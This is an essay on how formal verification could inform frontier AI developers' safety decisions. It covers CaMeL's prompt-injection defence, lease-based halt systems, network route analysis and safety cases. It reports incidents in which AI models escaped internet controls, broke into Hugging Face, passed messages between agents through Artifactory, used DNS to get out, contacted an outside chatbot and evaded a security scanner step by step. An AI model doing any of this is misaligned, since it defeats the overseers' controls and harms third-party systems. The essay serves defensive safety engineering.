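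*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) combines automatic verification with AI agents that write the annotations the verifier needs. It proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the kernels that AI wrote for one set of benchmark problems. Proving that a kernel computes the right result was harder, and worked only for a class of simple kernels that process each data element separately.

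Rounding makes it difficult to specify that a fast kernel matches the simple version it replaces. The fast kernel usually adds numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result, so requiring identical output would rule out most useful optimisations. An engineer can instead require the two to agree as formulas over real numbers, then bound the rounding error separately. Airbus similarly uses Fluctuat, a rounding-error analyser, to justify proofs about real numbers.

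Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, apply the first half of this idea to training. An AI model may be too large for one processor, so engineers divide its calculations among thousands. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B* on two processors, for example, they can split *A* into left and right halves and *B* into top and bottom halves:

*AB* = *A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₂*B*₂.

When a calculation is divided among processors, each processor calculates one product and the system adds the products. If an engineer leaves out the addition, training may produce wrong numbers for weeks without crashing. TrainVerify checks that the divided calculation is mathematically equivalent to the original. The paper reports using it on plans for training Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The check covers the plans but not the kernels that carry them out. These results show that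 the method can handle models of that size, but the paper does not claim that it changed how either company trained its model.

Compilers for AI processors can introduce errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a compiler bug that reduced the quality of some of Claude's answers. Claude's software chooses each word from the most probable candidates, which it was finding with a fast approximate method. For certain batch sizes, the compiled operation returned completely wrong candidates. Anthropic's usual evaluations had not shown the problem clearly.

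Requiring the operation always to return a highest-scoring candidate would have excluded the worst results. Anthropic switched to an exact method, accepting a small loss of efficiency, after users complained and engineers reproduced the fault. Formal work therefore did not change this decision, but the case shows that a one-line specification can matter to a frontier developer.

### Access to model weights

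Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. Many rules about access to weights resemble the cloud policies that Zelkova checks. A developer could use a solver to check whether the rules let anything outside a short list of serving programs read the weights. The solver would return either a proof that they don't or an example of a request that they would allow.

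Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company requires two people to authorise access to model weights and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Both rules can be stated precisely. For example, the second could be that no more than *L* bytes leave in any 24 hours. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and *L* is 10 gigabytes, copying them all would take at least 200 days. A service that sends a million 4-kilobyte answers a day would send only 4 gigabytes, so it could still operate under the limit.

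The calculation is simple, but the rule has to cover every route out of the system, including backups and maintenance tools. A proof about the byte-counting program would not show that all data passes through it. Anthropic presents these measures as security controls and does not claim to have proved them.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes simplifying the whole system by building data centres with only the features needed to run an AI model, fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. Their designers would use formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. RAND says developers could build them with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. RAND's next step would be detailed design and prototypes.

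### Isolation of running jobs

AI developers use shared machines to run experiments, customers' requests and code written by AI agents. The main property they need is that a job can read and change only what its owner has assigned to it. The seL4 and Nitro proofs already establish versions of this property, and Kani has checked parts of Firecracker.

A developer can benefit from some of this work without doing any proofs. For example, if it rents servers with Graviton5 processors, they come with Amazon's isolation component. But most training and inference runs on GPUs or other specialised chips, which have their own memory, drivers and internal software. The published proofs for Nitro and seL4 do not cover how those chips behave, so isolation on the main processor is much better supported than isolation across a whole training system.

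Machines also need to communicate securely, and WireGuard is a widely used program for encrypting their connections. Its key-agreement code in the Linux kernel is only about 1,200 lines long. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to prove, with the help of AI, that this code follows the protocol's specification and uses memory safely. The project's schedule is deliberately short because it is meant to test whether such proofs are practical at commercial speed.

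### Limiting what an AI agent can do

An AI agent that reads emails and web pages may encounter instructions from strangers. If it follows them, it may use its access to files or payments against its owner. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system that keeps the user's instructions separate from untrusted text.

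Suppose a user asks an agent to send the sales report to the address in Bob's latest email. One AI model, which sees only this request, writes a short program:

```python
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = extract(email, "the address Bob gives")
report  = get_file("sales_report")
send(report, to=address)
```

A second AI model, which reads the email but cannot use any tools, carries out the `extract` step. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs each line of the program and records where every value came from. Even if the email contains the words "delete all files", the program has no line that deletes files, and the email cannot add one.

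The email can still affect the address, so the interpreter checks a policy before sending anything, such as "send a file only to people who already have permission to read it". It has recorded that `address` came from an email and that `report` is a private file, so it can stop the message or ask the user. The guarantee depends on the policy and the interpreter, not on either AI model recognising an attack. The researchers did not produce a machine-checked proof of the interpreter.

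CaMeL, a research prototype, completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face such attacks, compared with 84% for a system without this protection. Some tasks do not fit the design because the next step depends on what a document says. Users also have to write policies, and may start approving everything if approval requests are too frequent.

Amazon already sells a simpler kind of control. In December 2025 it announced a feature of its AgentCore service that checks each of an agent's tool calls against policies in Cedar, the language it had designed for automatic analysis. The check happens outside the agent, so the agent's own reasoning cannot change the result. In simplified form, a company might write:

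```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when   { context.amount <= 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { principal.role == "support" };
```

Cedar denies any request that no policy permits, so a solver can prove that these two policies never allow a refund over $500, or any refund by anyone outside the support team, however an agent words its request.

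But each check covers only one call, so an agent that issued ten $500 refunds to the same customer would pass every check and pay out $5,000. To prevent this, the company would have to keep a running total, pass it to Cedar, and make sure that two simultaneous refunds are not both checked against a total that includes neither. Cedar's analysis cannot prove that last condition, because it depends on the order of events. To prove it, an engineer would need a design model much like the one for the two-copy store.

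## How precise must a description be to change a frontier AI developer's decision?

Developers write most of their safety rules in ordinary prose. Making a rule more precise takes work, which is worthwhile only if it changes someone's decision. The table shows one requirement, that staff can stop an AI model that is doing something dangerous, at six levels of precision. A job here means a training run, a test or any other task for which an AI model produces output.

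| Level | What it could look like | A decision it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Prose policy | Staff must be able to stop any job quickly | Whether to build a halt system, and who may use it |
| Named invariant | No job produces output more than 35 seconds after a halt order | Whether a particular halt system is good enough |
| Checked design model | A description of messages, delays and crashes, checked against the invariant | Which design to build |
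| Code checked against the design | A tool compares logs from the halt system with the design model | Whether to install a new version of the software |
| Proof of the code | In every possible run, the software produces no output without permission | Whether to rely on the software when an AI model may be attacking it |
| Formal account of an AI model's behaviour in the world | Nothing the job does before it stops causes serious harm | Whether to run the AI model at all |

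The later levels rely on the earlier ones. For example, an engineer cannot check a design without an invariant, and no tool can decide whether 35 seconds is soon enough.

### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the software running the AI model checks each job's permission and refuses further requests from a job that staff or monitors have stopped. The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until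 service returns.

The following example is an illustration, and does not describe OpenAI's design or any other company's. A controller receives halt orders, and an engine runs the AI model. In the simplest design, the controller sends the engine a message telling it to stop. A model checker would soon find this counterexample:

1. The connection between the controller and the engine fails.
2. Somebody orders a halt, and the controller sends the message.
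3. The message never arrives, so the job continues.

Sending the message again doesn't help while the connection is down.

In a second design, the engine may produce output only while it holds a lease, a permission that expires after 20 seconds. The engine regularly requests new leases, and the controller stops granting them once it receives a halt order. If the connection fails, the lease runs out and the job stops.

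The engine counts the 20 seconds from the moment it sends its request. Suppose the halt order reaches the controller at time *H*. The controller must have granted the job's last lease by then, so the engine must have requested it by then too. If the engine's clock can be wrong by 1%, 20 seconds on that clock may really last 20 / 0.99, or about 20.2 seconds. With another 5 seconds for output that is already on its way, the job's output ends by

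*H* + 20.2 + 5 = *H* + 25.2 seconds.

Network delays do not appear in this sum, so the limit holds however slow the network is.

A programmer might instead start counting when the lease arrives, which seems just as natural. But the controller could grant a lease immediately before the halt order, and the network could delay it by *d* seconds. Output could then continue until *H* + *d* + 25.2, so any delay above 9.8 seconds would break the 35-second limit. In TLA+, the two versions differ by one word:

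```
ReceiveLease == leaseSent
                /\ lastOutput' = askedAt + 26    \* or: now + 26
                /\ leaseSent' = FALSE
                /\ UNCHANGED <<now, askedAt, halted, haltedAt>>

InTime       == [](halted => lastOutput <= haltedAt + 35)
```

Here 26 is the 25.2 seconds rounded up. TLC would confirm the version with `askedAt` for delays up to the limit the engineer sets, and would find a counterexample to the version with `now`, in which a lease is delayed.

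A design model that allows more than one request would expose another mistake:

1. The engine requests a lease at 0 seconds. The controller grants it, but the network delays the reply.
2. A halt order arrives at 1 second.
3. The engine gives up waiting and sends a new request at 30 seconds.
4. The first lease arrives at 31 seconds. The engine takes it for a reply to the second request and counts from 30.

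The job's output could then continue until 55.2 seconds, over 54 seconds after the halt order. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the requests so that the engine can match each lease to its request.

About a page of TLA+ would be enough to settle all these choices before anyone wrote the engine's code. The invariant alone would not be enough, because it is the same for every design.

The engineers would still have to choose the lease length. If the controller is down for more than 20 seconds, every job stops. Longer leases would let jobs survive longer outages, but the 35-second limit rules out leases above 29.7 seconds. To choose a length below that, they would need to know how often outages happen and what an interrupted job costs, which they could estimate by measurement or simulation.

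They would also have to check the assumptions. For example, if a virtual machine and its clock both freeze for a minute, the engine may resume with a lease that should have expired. A job might also have started a program on another machine, and that program would keep running after the AI model had stopped.

Once the engine exists, conformance checking could catch code that starts the count at the wrong moment. A proof of the code would take more work but would be most useful if the AI model itself might attack the engine, because testers can try only the attacks they think of. OpenAI has reason to worry about such attacks. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, its models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

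The 35 seconds start only when somebody orders a halt. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. The job still ran for about another two and a half hours, so a faster halt system would have made almost no difference.

OpenAI already had a rule for the time before a halt order. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts go to several teams at once, who are "expected to pause the activity" if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Software could enforce this by pausing the job after 30 minutes unless someone has marked the alert as false. If the September alert fell under the rule, automatic enforcement would have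 stopped the job about two hours sooner. Developers may gain more from making this rule exact than from proving the halt system's code correct.

### What a job can reach

OpenAI also announced in August that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or supporting service would not be enough to give unauthorised access to the internet. This is almost a specification. An engineer could list the components and their connections, assume that an attacker controls one component, and search for a route from the job to the internet. A tool would repeat the search for each component, so 200 components would require 200 searches, or 19,900 to cover every pair.

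Such a search might find routes like those used in the July break-in. OpenAI's research jobs used an internal service called Artifactory to obtain software packages. The AI models wrote files to it, which let supposedly separate agents leave each other messages. The models also used it to reach the internet. In September the route was DNS. Both services had a legitimate purpose and are easy to leave out of a diagram. If an engineer had assumed that jobs could only read from Artifactory, the search would have missed the messages between agents.

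A tool can avoid some of these omissions by building the list from the network's actual settings, as Zelkova does with customers' policies. The same search works for model weights if the engineer replaces the internet with the machines that store them. Each route it finds gives the developer a specific connection to remove. A checked design model is also precise enough here if it matches the real network.

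The right level of description for an agent's permissions depends on the harm. An invariant about single actions can block a large refund, while a limit on total refunds needs a design model that tracks earlier ones. Other harms are harder to specify. OpenAI describes an AI model that deliberately got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. The company paused internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Its monitors now have to identify the outcome a sequence is leading to, and nobody has a general formula for doing that.

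### When to pause training or release an AI model

The largest decisions still depend on criteria written in prose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that the company will not release an AI model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, the risks must also be sufficiently minimized during development. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the July break-in meant that OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold for hacking. A model can reach that threshold by carrying out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target without human guidance. People who agree on what the model did can still disagree about whether the attack was new or the target well defended.

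Even so, the policy affected what OpenAI did. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an AI model it was developing, might have Critical hacking capabilities. It then applied its strictest security rules to Astra and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the break-in, preliminary evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research, but does not mention any formal result.

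A developer can act on a vague rule if the people in charge are worried enough. A more precise rule would make it harder for them to ignore the evidence when they are under pressure to release a product, and would let outsiders check whether they followed it.

Engineers can make part of such a rule exact. Once somebody has classified an AI model, software can block any job that would run the model with tools but without monitoring. The classification is still a judgement, and if it is wrong, the software will apply the wrong rules.

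### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system's effects on the world will be acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts this would require. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least limits the probability of harm, if the world model is right. The paper describes weaker and stronger versions of each part, so a developer could start with the weaker ones.

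Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI could do most of the design and proof work. A proof checker rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so people could use designs from an AI model they do not trust, as long as a "gatekeeper" program checks the proof first.

Suppose an AI model controls the pump that empties a water tank 10 metres deep. Rain adds at most 1 metre an hour, and the pump can remove 1 metre an hour. At the start of each hour, a simple program checks the level. If it is 8 metres or less, the AI model controls the pump for the next hour. If it is higher, the program runs the pump at full power instead. A tank that starts at or below 9 metres will never rise above 9. If the level is 8 metres or less at a check, an hour of rain can raise it to 9 at most. If it is between 8 and 9, the pump removes at least as much water as the rain adds.

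This proof covers every possible AI model because it doesn't depend on how the model makes decisions. But it makes an assumption about rainfall, so if a storm adds 3 metres in an hour, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

### Can anyone describe the world precisely enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that the world model is the weak point. Engineers can estimate the heaviest rainfall, but the most concerning AI risks involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, which nobody can model nearly as well. Even with a good model, the verifier would need detailed measurements of the present situation, and people would have to keep inspecting the physical equipment to check that it still matched the proof.

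Omohundro has replied that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that are easy to verify. He adds that engineering fields already have reliable models and design rules, such as the rules chip designers follow to make their circuits work as intended. Critics answer that each of these models works only within a narrow field, and that engineers add large safety margins because they cannot calculate everything.

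The two sides are closer on one of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples, machines that make DNA. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require an accurate model of the human body and of how diseases spread. Omohundro says that they never proposed this. Instead, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes no others. Engineers could specify this useful property today, but biologists would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

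Such a list is much harder to write for an AI agent that works on the open internet. The agent might send a series of ordinary requests to another company's database and trigger a bug that nobody knew about. To rule this out, a proof would have to cover the code of the agent, the database, and every other system the agent can reach. People who read the agent's output are even harder to describe than databases. The developer could forbid all contact with other systems, but then the agent would be of little use.

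Omohundro has said that he is mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from AI attacks and does not expect anyone to verify large neural networks directly. His case for that narrower aim is strong, and it has become stronger as AI models have learned to write long proofs about real software. Dickson's objection still holds for the decision to release a general-purpose AI model, because making proofs easier to write does not improve the description of the world.

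### How ARIA changed its plans

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that was originally meant to put these ideas into practice. The programme's 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

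The programme published a new plan in May 2026, and Ammann gives two reasons for the change in *Safeguarded AI*. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA redirected £18 million it had set aside for adapting AI models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity, where Ammann cites the seL4 helicopter trial as evidence that the approach can work.

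Neither reason is that world models turned out to be impossible, and the programme still hopes to reach power grids, medical devices and other physical systems. Some of these would have a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour has been proved safe, as in the water tank. For more complicated systems, researchers hope to train neural networks to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. In the tank, the certificate is the condition that the water stays at or below 9 metres.

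The new plan also places more emphasis on people. Like Kleppmann, Ammann expects attention to shift to specifications, so the programme funds ways to help people write and examine them. It also funds research on who should choose the acceptable level of risk. A regulator who receives a proof would need good reason to believe it applies to the system actually in use, and a company might want to provide that assurance without revealing its secrets.

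ARIA's new priorities fit the pattern of earlier cases because security engineers can often state exactly what must never happen and have the authority to change the software. But the priorities do not yet give a developer a formal basis for deciding whether to release an AI model.

### Proofs about small neural networks

A different approach is to prove something about the neural network itself. The obvious method is to run it on every possible input. This is feasible for a network that picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. But an AI model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 pieces, which is too many to test.

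*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for shorter proofs about tiny transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, trained to pick the largest number. Researchers had worked out roughly how these networks did it. One part gives the most weight to the largest number, and another copies that number to the output. If a computer can calculate from the network's weights that this effect always outweighs every other effect in the network, that proves the answer is right without trying every input.

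Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for each of 151 trained networks. In general, shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and explanations that matched its workings more closely gave higher minimums.

They also found that any explanation leaves out many small effects with no obvious pattern. The network's real errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of each unexplained one. As these worst cases build up from one step to the next, the guaranteed accuracy can fall so low that it is useless.

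Later work extended the method to other small networks. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers as on a clock face, and found a mathematical explanation for a type of layer that had been especially hard to summarise. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) examined networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The time saving is modest, and the task is very small, with only 14,400 (120 × 120) inputs.

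These tasks also have an exact right answer, unlike most requests to a chatbot. For now, compact proofs are a good way to test whether researchers understand a network, but they are far from being able to support a decision about a frontier AI model.

### Combining proofs with test results

A developer can still use formal results as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Regulators rely on safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which an AI model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new AI models can behave in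 unexpected ways.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. It lists formal methods as one of seven kinds of evidence, which also include experiments, expert judgement and records from real use. A large claim can rest on several smaller ones, each supported by the kind of evidence that suits it.

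For example, a developer might claim that if an AI model tries to escape during training, its output will stop within 31 minutes. With the halt system from the earlier example and an automatic pause 30 minutes after any alert, the case could look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The monitor raises an alert within 30 seconds of an escape attempt | 300 staged attempts, with an alert in time for all of them |
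| The software orders a halt 30 minutes after an alert unless somebody has recorded a false alarm | Proof of a short program |
| Staff do not wrongly record a false alarm | Practice drills and records of past alerts |
| Output ends within 25.2 seconds of the halt order | Checked design model, and logs that match it |
| The engine's clock is never wrong by more than 1% | Measurements from the machines |

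The three stages add up to 30 minutes and 55.2 seconds. If any of the five claims is false, the argument fails.

If the monitor missed 1% of attempts, its chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%. If the other claims together have at most a 0.3% chance of failing during an escape attempt, the chance that at least one claim fails is at most 1% + 0.3% = 1.3%, whether or not the failures are related.

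The developer can use this sum to decide what to do next. Even a perfect proof of the engine's code could remove only part of the 0.3%. Another 300 staged attempts without a miss would lower the limit on the monitor's error rate to about 0.5%, so more testing would be a better use of effort. If the halt system were the weakest part, the developer would have good reason to commission the proof.

The calculation assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones. An AI model that can distinguish tests from real use, or that uses a method the testers did not consider, may be much harder to catch. Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal this.

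Lee and colleagues point out that AI systems keep changing, sometimes through updates that their owners do not control, so a safety case has to change with them. A new AI model may behave unlike the old one, so the developer would have to repeat the 300 attempts that make up the statistical part of the case. The reasoning behind the formal part, the 25.2-second limit, does not depend on which model is running, so the limit would still apply unless the new model is capable enough to tamper with the clock or find a way around the engine.
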